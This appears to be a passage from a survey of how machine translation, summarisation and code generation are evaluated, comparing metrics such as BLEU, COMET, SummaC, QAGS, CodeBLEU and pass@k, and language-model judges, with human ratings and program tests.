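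Scores also vary from rater to rater. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rate ten English–Japanese translations of the same documents, including one by a human. When raters saw one translation at a time, two raters' scores for the same text differed by an average of 20 points out of 100. When they saw three side by side, the difference fell to 17 points, and the average time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The human translation ranked fifth when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three together. WMT adopted the side-by-side method for 2026.

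Because of this variation, a metric's agreement with people means little without knowing how well people agree with each other. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2026) tested translation metrics on subjects unlike those in their training data. The metrics seemed robust at the segment level, with agreement of up to 0.69. Most of this apparent robustness disappeared once the comparison accounted for how much the annotators varied, and the metrics did noticeably worse than people on chemistry texts.

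### The WMT results of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 evaluation tested 48 automatic scorers, including old string metrics, neural metrics and language-model judges, on the same data. It covered 16 language pairs, with output from around 20 translation systems per pair, and compared the scores mostly with ESA ratings. The table shows some of the averages that Lavie and colleagues reported for the 14 language pairs with reference translations.

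| Scorer | Method | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | language-model judge, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | reasoning model with a reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | language-model judge, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | neural comparison with a reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | matching runs of characters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | neural comparison with a reference | 0.770 | 0.553 |
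| BLEU | matching n-grams | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | network trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |

GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking systems but much worse than BLEU at ranking translations of the same passage. YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore were the top three at this segment-level task. COMET-22 did worse than BLEU at both levels, although its family of metrics had clearly beaten BLEU in Microsoft's data. At the segment level, YiSi-1 scored only 0.019 higher than COMET-22, so the order of the reference-based metrics matters less than the gap between them and the language-model judges.

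The organisers called the result surprising and offered several possible reasons. They had chosen source texts for their difficulty. The segments were longer than in earlier years, often whole paragraphs, which left fewer of them to score. The evaluation also covered more languages and a wider range of translation quality. This could hurt metrics trained on earlier WMT ratings, because such metrics are less reliable on unfamiliar languages and subjects.

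Lavie and colleagues tested some other explanations. Replacing SPA with ordinary pairwise accuracy hardly changed the scores, so the measure of agreement was not responsible. Excluding translation systems that developers had probably tuned on metrics raised COMET-22's score from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU but still behind YiSi-1 and chrF.

The lack of a reference explains part of the judges' low segment scores. The organisers gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 only the source and the translation. TASER, which is built on OpenAI's o3, had one version with the reference and one without. The reference raised its segment score from 0.499 to 0.549, about level with the best string metrics, and its system score from 0.833 to 0.846.

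A reference translation helps a metric only if the translation is good. At WMT25, raters also scored the professional reference translations, without assuming they were correct. The reference ranked alone at the top in five language pairs, including English into Arabic, Estonian and Icelandic. In three others it ranked much lower: 9th to 11th of 19 for English–Russian, 11th to 13th of 19 for English–Chinese, and 9th to 12th of 21 for Czech–German. Lavie and colleagues compared each scorer's system-level agreement with human ratings in the two groups. Agreement was 0.14 to 0.16 lower with the poor references for BLEU, chrF, BERTScore, YiSi-1 and a variant of BLEU. It was 0.04 lower for COMET-22 and 0.03 lower for GPT-4.1, but almost 0.2 higher for several small language models.

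Some of those gains may come from the languages themselves, since a small model is likely to know more Russian and Chinese than Estonian or Icelandic, but that would not explain why the string metrics got worse. BLEU and chrF score a translation by its closeness to the reference, so a better translation loses points wherever it differs from a mediocre reference. This weakness becomes more serious as machine translations become better than some professional references. It also makes the string metrics' good average in 2025 harder to explain, because they achieved it despite the three poor sets of references.

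The organisers' choice of passages may have helped string metrics. To save effort, the organisers showed raters only the half of the source texts that the systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF. This left out groups of translations with nearly identical wording, which are the hardest for a string metric to tell apart.

The October 2026 results, reported in that year's *Findings*, cover eight main language directions. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, reprints the scores. The new segment-level measure correlates differences in score between translations of the same text, so its values cannot be compared with those from 2025.

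| Scorer | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (judge) | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (judge) | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| Judge built on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.884 | 0.510 |

The newest judges led at both levels without using a reference. An older open model used as a judge ranked below chrF, so the gain comes from stronger models, not just from using a language model. The references had also changed. WMT announced beforehand that they would be machine translations that people had edited or that software had selected and checked. Since string metrics did so much worse with poor references the year before, part of the judges' lead may be due to these references.

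### How the choice of systems decides which metric is best

A metric's rank also depends on which translation systems the organisers included. Shayegh and Kazemi explain this by splitting the MQM score into penalties for adequacy and fluency errors. The raters' overall ranking of the systems follows whichever penalty varies more from system to system, so metrics that track that penalty rank higher.

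Two invented groups of three systems make this clear. The numbers are penalties, so lower is better.

| Group | System | Adequacy | Fluency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | B | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 | C | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | D | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | E | 1.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | F | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In the first group, a metric that responds only to adequacy agrees with the raters on all three pairs, and one that responds only to fluency gets all three wrong. In the second group, the results are reversed. The metrics and the raters' rules are the same in both groups.

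Shayegh and Kazemi measure the balance with a number they call β:

β = variance of adequacy ÷ (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

The value is about 0.98 in the first group and 0.02 in the second. Real groups are less extreme because systems that are better at one are often better at the other. Still, Shayegh and others had already found that WMT's recent MQM data favoured metrics that respond to adequacy, because of which systems it included.

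That is reassuring for anyone concerned about meaning, but nobody planned it, and a different set of systems could reverse it. Shayegh and Kazemi therefore let the researcher choose the balance between adequacy and fluency. Their method weights the systems as equally as possible while bringing β to a chosen value. To test it, they altered real metrics so that some followed adequacy more closely and others fluency. Across 11 WMT datasets from 2021 to 2024, raising β made the evaluation favour the metrics altered towards adequacy more.

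They then applied the method to versions of two leading neural metrics, MetricX and xCOMET. On Chinese–English data from 2023, the order of the metrics changed as β moved, but on English–German data from 2024 it stayed largely the same. The choice of systems can therefore sometimes change which metric ranks first. The method cannot create a balance of adequacy and fluency that the available systems don't support, and people may disagree about whether an error belongs to adequacy or fluency. Removing systems at random also changed the rankings, mainly for reasons other than that balance.

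### Meaning errors behind a high average

A metric can rank systems well without detecting errors of meaning. If the more accurate systems are also more fluent, a metric that measures only fluency will put them in the right order. It will overrate a fluent system that gets facts wrong, but its correlation with human ratings will not reveal this unless the test includes such a system.

Averaging also almost hides rare errors. Suppose two systems are equally good, except that one reverses the meaning of 2 passages in every 100. Even if a judge caught every reversal and scored it 0 instead of 90, that system's average would fall by only 1.8 points. Lavie and colleagues calculated that two systems' scores must differ by 6.1 points with GPT-4.1 as the judge, or 3.0 points with BLEU, before there is an 80% chance that human raters would also find a significant difference. A user who followed that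 guide would treat the two systems as equal, though one of them is unsafe for medical reports.

The 2025 evaluation also tested whether scorers could mark where the errors were, which shows more directly whether they found the same faults as people. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites F1 scores of between 9% and 13% for the best automatic scorers, all based on language models, and 47% for a human annotator. F1 runs from 0 to 100% and falls both when a scorer misses errors and when it marks correct text. So scorers whose system rankings agreed closely with people's still did not match them on most of the individual errors.

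The averages concealed some useless translations. Several systems at WMT25 produced the wrong language, dialect or script, such as standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. These systems had passed the automatic filter that selected systems for human rating. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each scorer could identify translations rated below 10 out of 100, using the cut-off that worked best for that scorer. For English–Serbian, a second human annotator reached an F1 of 86% and Claude 4 reached 73%. BLEU reached only 18% and chrF 17%, although both had respectable averages at the system level. For English–Russian, where such failures were rare, even the second annotator reached only 13%.

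Gao and colleagues propose using metrics to reduce human rating, not replace it. People rate a small sample of the output, and the metric scores all of it. The sample shows how far the metric's comparison of two systems is off, so researchers can correct the result for the metric's bias. The number of ratings saved depends on how closely the differences between the systems' metric scores match the differences between their human ratings from passage to passage. If the correlation between these differences is 0.63, its square is about 0.4, and the researcher needs roughly 40% fewer human ratings for the same precision. The correction applies only to the average difference between the systems, so someone still has to check individual outputs to find a rare reversal of meaning.

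## Factual errors annotated in summaries, and the metrics built to catch them

Summarisation researchers have done much of this checking by hand, reading a system's summary next to the article and marking every statement the article does not support. Unsupported text is called a hallucination, and a summary with none is called faithful.

Checking summaries for factual errors became more necessary when summarisers stopped copying whole sentences from the article. By 2019 the leading systems were abstractive, meaning they wrote their own sentences. Most studies of their errors use two collections of news articles, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. In CNN/DailyMail, the reference summary joins an editor's bullet points and is about three sentences long. In XSum, the reference summary is the opening sentence of a BBC article, and the system sees only the rest of the article.

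### Counts of unsupported statements

Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, found factual errors in 60 of 200 summaries by abstractive systems, ignoring clumsy language. One article reported that a teacher, Brady Olson, had tackled a student who opened fire at a school, but according to the summary, Olson opened fire.

XSum summaries were much less faithful to their articles. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three trained annotators mark unsupported words in the reference summary and four system summaries for each of 500 articles. Some of these words misused material from the article, as when a summary called Sadiq Khan, then a candidate for mayor of London, the "former London mayor". More often, they added information that was not in the article.

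Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained text the article did not support, as did 77% of the references. The references were the articles' opening sentences, where journalists often give a name or date without repeating it later. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but the systems' additions mostly were not. BertS2S, the most faithful system, had unsupported text in 73.1% of its summaries. Annotators who could consult Wikipedia and Google agreed that only 7.8% of all its summaries were true despite containing unsupported text.

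This is a problem for any metric that compares a summary with the reference. On XSum, a system loses points for leaving out details that the article doesn't contain, and a system that guesses them may gain points.

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), the largest of these early studies, also classified any errors in each sentence into seven types. It collected annotations for 2,250 summaries, written by five systems for CNN/DailyMail and four for XSum. The paper illustrates the error types with a short text about the first Ebola vaccine, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2019, five years after the outbreak.

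| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Relation | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." |
| Entity | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." |
| Circumstance | "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014." |
| Coreference | a sentence starts with "They say", but "they" refers to nobody |
| Link between statements | human trials come before the sequencing of the virus, not after |
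| Not in the article | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." |
| Grammar | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

At least one sentence was wrong in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries. On CNN/DailyMail the most common errors were wrong entities and unclear pronouns, while on XSum they were wrong entities and statements not in the article.

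The pointer-generator network can either copy a word from the article or choose one from its vocabulary, and its error rate depended heavily on copying. On CNN/DailyMail, where it often copied entire sentences, 26% of its summaries contained an error, compared with more than 96% on XSum, where copying is of little use.

### ROUGE scores of false summaries

One of the XSum articles is about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative politician who had just won his party's nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary began "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London", which gets the party, the first name and the event wrong. Its ROUGE-1 score was 45.7, well above the 38.4 that BertS2S, the best system, averaged over the 500 articles. (By this time researchers usually reported ROUGE as an F1 score, which combines recall with precision.) BertS2S's own summary of the article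 was accurate and scored higher, at 66.7, but someone who saw only the 45.7 would have had no reason to suspect that the other summary was false.

Across all the annotated summaries, Maynez and colleagues found a rank correlation with faithfulness of 0.20 for ROUGE-1 and 0.16 for ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues had found a weaker correlation on CNN/DailyMail. Five people rated each summary's consistency with its article, for 100 articles and 13 systems, and the Pearson correlation between their ratings and ROUGE was at most 0.08. With ten references instead of one, it was at most 0.03.

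ROUGE looks much better at the system level. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had three experts rate 16 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles for consistency, fluency, coherence and relevance. They then used Kendall's τ to compare the experts' ranking of the systems with each metric's. For consistency, τ was 0.53 for ROUGE-1, 0.71 for ROUGE-3 and 0.15 for ROUGE-L.

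Copying can explain much of this agreement. Fabbri and colleagues also measured the length of the passages each system copied from the article. This measure doesn't depend on the meaning of the words or on any reference, yet its τ with consistency was 0.65, higher than that of every metric except ROUGE-3 and one version of BERTScore. Systems that wrote more three-word phrases not found in the article had lower consistency. ROUGE-3 rewards long matching phrases, so it may have ranked the systems well largely because it favoured those that copied.

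Pagnoni and colleagues corrected for this kind of effect. In their data, a metric that simply gave three-sentence summaries higher scores than one-sentence summaries would correlate with factual accuracy, because the longer summaries come from CNN/DailyMail, where errors are less common. They therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the average differences between systems and between datasets. The partial correlation with factual accuracy was 0.14 for ROUGE-1 and 0.10 for BLEU.

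The error-type annotations show why the figures are so low. ROUGE-L was best at detecting statements that were not in the article, because invented content adds words that the reference lacks. It correlated negatively with errors of relation, entity and circumstance, which reuse most of the right words, as the false report of a fracture does.

Similarity scores are still misleading for current language models. In *Simulating Meaning, Nevermore! Introducing ICR*, Perez, Bhaduri and Chadha (2026) compared language models' summaries of themes in five datasets with summaries written by people. The models' summaries scored high on similarity of wording and meaning, but human analysts found them consistently less accurate than the human-written ones, especially on ideas that recurred in the data.

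### Disagreement between annotators

People who annotate errors by hand often disagree. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 if annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, kappa for marking individual words was between 0.67 and 0.73. Pagnoni and colleagues gave crowd workers training and a qualifying test, and kappa was 0.58 for whether a sentence was factual. When all three workers agreed that a sentence was wrong, kappa for the type of error was only 0.39. The workers' majority verdict was more dependable, with a kappa of 0.86 when compared with an expert's.

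Untrained raters can mistake bad form for bad content. In *SummEval*, the correlation between crowd workers' and experts' scores was close to zero. One summary was factually correct but repeated itself ("caught on camera camera camera"). Experts gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while crowd workers gave it only 3.2 for consistency. A smoother summary with factual errors got 3.4 for consistency from crowd workers and 2 from experts. Agreement among the experts was 0.41 in the first round, below the crowd workers' 0.49. It rose to 0.71 only after the experts had seen one another's scores and reconsidered the largest differences.

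Researchers also disagree about what counts as an error. Maynez and colleagues accept an added detail, such as the year of an election, if it is true, while others count every addition as an inconsistency. Source texts differ too. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, put the missing opening sentence back into the XSum articles before asking for judgments, so a name that appeared only there counted as supported. The same summary could pass in their study and fail in the one by Maynez and colleagues. Error rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

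### Entailment metrics

Since ROUGE could not detect these errors, researchers built metrics that compare the summary with the article instead of a reference. Most took one of two approaches, and a simplified version of an example from Wang and colleagues shows how each works. A report on a rugby match contains these two sentences:

- "Joel Moon scored his first try of the season."
- "Leeds have now gone six matches without losing to the Tigers."

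One system's summary reads, "Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season. Leeds are unbeaten in six matches against the Tigers." The second sentence is correct, but the first names the wrong player.

Entailment metrics use a model trained for natural language inference. Such a model takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first text is the article and the second is the summary, the probability of implication can serve as a faithfulness score.

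Early attempts to detect factual errors in summaries failed. The models had been trained on pairs of short sentences, and one classified sentences from real summaries with 52% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) therefore created more suitable training data for its metric, FactCC. A program took a sentence from a news article and paraphrased it by translating it into another language and back. It labelled both the original and the paraphrase as consistent with the article. To make inconsistent sentences, it added or removed a "not", or swapped a name, number or pronoun for another. It also repeated or deleted some words at random to train the model to handle clumsy text.

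This produced about a million examples at almost no cost. FactCC was trained to compare one summary sentence with the whole article, and it scored 74% on 503 sentences that the researchers had labelled themselves. Its training examples included errors like the replacement of Moon with Sinfield. It did less well with errors that no simple rule produces, such as violations of common sense, and it could not detect a contradiction between two sentences of the same summary.

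Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, found that ordinary inference models work much better if they compare one sentence with one sentence. SummaC calculates the probability of implication for every pair. For the rugby report, the model might give these values:

| Article sentence | "Kevin Sinfield scored…" | "Leeds are unbeaten…" |
|---|---|---|
| "Joel Moon scored…" | 0.04 | 0.00 |
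| "Leeds have now…" | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Highest value | 0.04 | 0.98 |

The simplest version of SummaC keeps the highest value in each column, which represents the best support that the article offers for that summary sentence, and averages the results:

score = (0.04 + 0.98) ÷ 2 = 0.51

In an example from the SummaC paper, the article did not support the last of three summary sentences. When the inference model processed the full article and summary at once, it gave a 0.91 probability that the article implied the summary. The sentence-by-sentence method scores each summary sentence against every article sentence and averages the highest scores. It gave (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.67, and the 0.04 identifies the unsupported sentence. A trained version, SummaC-Conv, uses all the scores for each summary sentence instead of only the highest, because one wrong score can distort the maximum.

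Splitting the text can give a low score to a correct summary sentence that combines facts from two parts of the article, because no single article sentence implies all of it.

### Question-answering metrics

Question-answering metrics assume that a faithful summary and its article should give the same answers to the same questions. Earlier metrics of this type, such as those in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019), took their questions from the article or a reference summary to test whether a summary contained the important information. To test faithfulness, the questions have to come from the summary being evaluated. Wang and colleagues did this in QAGS, and another group did much the same in FEQA.

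QAGS picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and a language model writes questions that have these as their answers. After discarding poor questions, it keeps the 20 most probable. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the article. The score for a question is the F1 overlap between the words of the two answers, and the metric averages these scores. With two questions, the rugby summary would score as follows:

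| Question | Answer from summary | Answer from article | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scored their first try of the season? | Kevin Sinfield | Joel Moon | 0 |
| For how many matches are Leeds unbeaten? | six | six | 1 |

The average is 0.5, close to SummaC's 0.51, and the table shows the mistake. On 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments of correctness, compared with 0.29 for ROUGE-1. On XSum, the correlations were 0.17 for QAGS and 0.13 for ROUGE-1.

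The method fails when the question itself contains the error. Maynez and colleagues built a similar metric, and its correlation with faithfulness was only 0.04, compared with 0.43 for a simple entailment score. One summary gave "the loss of a coal mine" as the cause of a South Yorkshire coal mine's collapse. The program generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer from both texts was "coal", so the unsupported part of the sentence did not lower the score. In the rugby example, the question might be what Kevin Sinfield had scored. If the answering model returned "his first try of the season" from the article regardless of the name, the false sentence would get full marks.

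### Copying and other shallow features

Each of these metrics did well in the paper that introduced it, and most did worse elsewhere. Laban and colleagues tested them on six annotated datasets. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of consistent summaries a metric accepts and the share of inconsistent ones it rejects. A metric that labels every summary the same way scores 50%. The table includes a program that checks only whether the names in a summary also occur in the article.

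| Metric | FactCC's test set | XSum (Maynez and colleagues) | FRANK | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name check | 55.0 | 63.3 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| FEQA | 53.6 | 56.0 | 69.9 | 58.7 |
| FactCC | 75.9 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| SummaC-Conv | 89.5 | 66.4 | 81.6 | 74.4 |

FactCC was strong on its own test set but close to guessing on XSum, where the name check beat both FactCC and FEQA. Even SummaC-Conv, the best on average, was right only 74% of the time. In FRANK, after the correction for systems and datasets, FactCC had a Pearson correlation of 0.20 with human judgments. The two question-answering metrics, QAGS (0.06) and FEQA (0.00), did worse than ROUGE-1.

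The results on XSum are poor partly because its summaries share so little wording with the articles. FactCC's training examples of consistent sentences were copies and close paraphrases. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) lists FactCC's failure on highly abstractive summaries as a weakness.

A summary copied from the article is almost always faithful to it. Wang and colleagues noted that QAGS gives its highest score when the "summary" is the entire article, and Maynez and colleagues noted that anyone could game an entailment metric by submitting the article's first sentence. In *SummEval*, experts gave a program that always copied the first three sentences 4.98 out of 5 for consistency, and gave the human-written references 4.47. The experts were right, but a researcher who measures only faithfulness may mistake more copying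 for better understanding. In 2022, Ladhak and colleagues raised this objection to systems reported to be more faithful, and proposed comparing each one with a baseline that copies to the same extent.

Maynez and colleagues suggested using an entailment metric together with ROUGE, so that a summary has to be both relevant and supported by the article. When they used entailment scores to choose among four systems' summaries of each article, the share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9%, the best system's figure, to 31.5%. But ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9, so a researcher using ROUGE alone would have rejected the improvement.

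Ramprasad and Wallace later tested whether factuality metrics measure factuality. They trained a simple model on superficial features of the summaries, and it came reasonably close to the best specialised metrics. They could also raise most metrics' scores by adding harmless sentences to a summary without correcting anything. Averaging sentence scores makes this easy. If someone adds two well-supported sentences to the rugby summary, each with a value of 0.98, its SummaC score rises from 0.51 to 0.75, even though the summary still wrongly credits Moon's try to Sinfield.

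### ROUGE as the answer key for hallucination detectors

Researchers also used ROUGE to evaluate hallucination detectors. A hallucination detector predicts whether a language model's answer is false, for example from the model's uncertainty. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers were false. Many calculated ROUGE between each answer and a reference answer, and counted any answer that scored below a threshold as a hallucination.

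Suppose the reference answer is "Joel Moon". The correct answer "It was Joel Moon who scored the first try of the season" contains both words, but its ten other words lower its precision, so its ROUGE-L F1 score is 0.29. The false answer "Joel Sinfield" scores 0.5. If a threshold between these scores decided which answers counted as correct, a detector would earn credit for flagging the correct answer and accepting the false one.

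Janiak and colleagues showed in 2025 that using ROUGE to label answers as true or false had overstated how well the detectors worked. Several established methods did much worse when the labels came from a language-model judge that agreed more closely with people. If ROUGE labels long answers as false, a detector can score well by flagging long answers.

### Language-model judges of faithfulness

By 2026 many researchers were asking a language model to do the annotators' work, with prompts that resemble the instructions people used to get. For summaries of financial texts, *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives GPT-4.1 the source, a list of key facts and ten types of error to look for, including swapped names, reversed negations and invented causes. The model checks each summary twice, and the summary counts as hallucinated if it finds an error either time.

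Other judges first divide the text into separate claims. *HalluScan* (2026) defines the score as:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

The rugby summary would again score 0.5, because one of its two claims is supported. Correct claims can offset a serious error as easily here as in SummaC, so a summary with nine correct claims and one reversed diagnosis gets 0.9.

In a 2026 competition on summarising conversations between doctors and patients, the organisers had the open model Gemma 4 31B check each note claim by claim. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) reports that the best entry had unsupported content in only 0.08% of its claims. The official ranking used a simpler score that matched keywords and entities with a reference. Across 21 entries, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.91, which seems to support counting matches as a way to rank systems,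 though the paper cautions that agreement on single notes may be weaker. The two scores are also not fully independent, because a language model wrote the references.

Two language-model judges can also disagree about almost every error. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the same 1,000 summaries by a small model. GPT-5.2 found no hallucinations, while Claude found them in 25.5% of the summaries. Five people then examined 200 of the summaries without knowing the judges' verdicts. They confirmed 93% of the verdicts on which the judges agreed. When the judges disagreed, GPT-5.2 was right in only 38% of cases, because it gave high faithfulness scores to summaries with minor factual errors.

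## Comparisons with program tests and clinical findings

For a few kinds of text, researchers can test correctness more directly than by asking a judge. They can run a program and see whether its output is right, compare the findings in a radiology report with a radiologist's, or check whether the objects named in a caption are in the photograph. These tests show how often a text that resembles the reference is also correct.

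### BLEU scores of working and broken programs

Researchers at first scored machine-written code with BLEU, treating a program as a sequence of words and symbols. Suppose the reference is this Python function:

```
def add_tax(price, tax):
    return price + tax
```

It has 12 tokens, counting each name and symbol as one. Two candidates copy the first line and change the second:

| Second line | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | BLEU | Result for a price of 100 and a tax of 20 |
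|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return price - tax` | 11/12 | 9/11 | 8/10 | 7/9 | 0.83 | 80 |
| `return tax + price` | 12/12 | 8/11 | 7/10 | 6/9 | 0.76 | 120 |

The first candidate subtracts the tax, yet it scores higher than the second, which works perfectly.

In *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020), Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues compared BLEU with program behaviour on a larger scale. Their system, TransCoder, translates functions between C++, Java and Python. They counted a translation as correct if it returned the same output as the reference for every test input.

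| Translation | Identical to the reference | BLEU | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C++ | 24.7% | 97.0 | 80.9% |
| C++ to Java | 3.1% | 85.4 | 60.9% |
| C++ to Python | 6.7% | 70.1 | 44.5% |
| Java to Python | 3.7% | 68.1 | 35.0% |
| Python to C++ | 4.9% | 65.4 | 32.2% |
| Python to Java | 0.8% | 64.6 | 24.7% |

On average, BLEU and the program tests ranked the six translation directions in the same order, with a Pearson correlation of 0.98. These averages don't support Lachaux and colleagues' conclusion that BLEU does not correlate well with correctness. However, the level of a BLEU score can be misleading. A score of 85.4 looks close to perfect, but 39% of those Java functions failed.

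The evidence against BLEU is stronger for individual programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex model and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The paper compared the BLEU scores of Codex's passing and failing solutions within each problem, so differences in difficulty between problems could not affect the result. The scores overlapped heavily, and failing programs often scored higher than passing ones. *VerilogEval* (2023) found a similar overlap for Verilog, a language for describing circuits.

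The overlap persists in newer work. In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) tested a language model from Meta that decompiles programs, turning machine-level code back into a higher-level form. They generated 1,024 random C programs, each computing a checksum from its intermediate values. After the model decompiled each program, they recompiled and ran the result. A different checksum meant that the program's behaviour had changed. For programs compiled without optimisation, the average BLEU score was 0.77 for both those that passed and those that failed. With heavy optimisation, the average was 0.60 for passes and 0.57 for failures. Random programs are unlike the code people write, so these figures may not hold for ordinary software.

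### CodeBLEU and programmers' ratings

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to repair the metric by adding information about how programs work:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × weighted match + γ × syntax match + δ × data-flow match

The four weights add up to 1, and in the basic version each is 0.25. The weighted match counts single tokens and gives keywords such as "return" five times the weight of other tokens. The syntax match parses both texts into trees that represent their grammatical structure and removes the leaves, which hold details such as variable names. It then calculates the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate. The data-flow match calculates the same share for links that record where each variable gets its value.

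The data-flow match catches some errors that BLEU misses. In one example, a function that should return the average of a list ends with "return x" instead of "return y". It scores 95.47 out of 100 on BLEU and 100 on syntax match, but its data flow differs because the returned value comes from another variable.

Changing an operator leaves the data flow intact. In the tax example, the subtracting function takes its values from the same variables as the reference, and the tree differs only in a leaf. By the definitions in the paper, its score is:

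CodeBLEU = (0.83 + 0.95 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.94

The correct function with the swapped variables also gets 0.94, so CodeBLEU can't separate the working program from the broken one.

Ren and colleagues reported correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 between CodeBLEU and programmers' ratings, slightly higher than BLEU's on all three tasks. Each correlation rests on only three or four systems. On one task, fixing bugs in Java functions, all three systems had BLEU scores above 90, but programmers rated them between 1.4 and 2.0 out of 5. Fixing a small bug changes only a few tokens, so a system that leaves the bug in place still matches most of the reference. CodeBLEU ranked the three systems correctly but gave them all scores above 80.

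In *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation* (2023), three of the researchers examined 100 programs that ChatGPT had written from descriptions. Only 31 did the same thing as their reference programs. The researchers noted that a program with a high CodeBLEU score was not necessarily equivalent to its reference. Vague descriptions caused some of the mismatches.

*Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022) compared six metrics with programmers' ratings of how helpful short Python solutions were. Asked to join a list of strings, one system wrote `set(['a','b','b'])`, which doesn't join the strings and gets the list wrong, but still scored 48.09 out of 100 on BLEU. Across the 472 tasks, Codex and an older system had almost the same BLEU scores, 33.0 and 33.1, although programmers rated Codex higher, at 60 versus 40 when converted to a 100-point scale. Codex also scored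 higher on chrF, a character-based metric, with 42.8 versus 32.7.

Five systems give only ten pairs to compare, so Evtikhiev and colleagues created artificial systems by replacing between 1% and 30% of a real system's outputs with better or worse ones. They then checked whether each metric agreed with the programmers about which system in a pair was significantly better, if either was. CodeBLEU disagreed with the programmers on 16.5% of pairs, BLEU on 18.0% and chrF on 8.5%. On a second dataset, of code for a card game, CodeBLEU disagreed on 62.5% of pairs. That dataset had only two real systems, with similar scores, so most of its pairs were hard to separate. Still, neither result suggests that CodeBLEU solved the problem by using syntax and data flow.

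### pass@k and the move to running code

Programmers can write a correct function in countless ways, so no reference can represent them all. Tests avoid this problem because they check only what the function does. They also match ordinary practice, since developers usually accept new code only after it passes tests. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) published 18,356 programs with test cases for this kind of evaluation. *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation* (2021) cited five works that checked generated code with tests.

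Researchers usually report the results as pass@k. A model writes k programs for each problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one of them passes all its tests. The result depends on luck if the model writes only k programs, so Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 per problem and counted the number c that passed. The score is the average of this value over all problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

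C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is therefore the probability that k programs drawn at random from the n would all fail. If 2 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is:

1 − C(8, 5) ÷ C(10, 5) = 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78

The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k would give 0.67 here. Its estimates are too low on average because it allows the five draws to include the same program more than once.

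Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems when it wrote one program for each, and 70.2% when it wrote 100 and at least one had to work. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can find a working program among the 100. A version with further training solved 77.5% with 100 programs, but only 44.5% when Chen and colleagues picked the program for each problem that the model gave the highest average probability per token.

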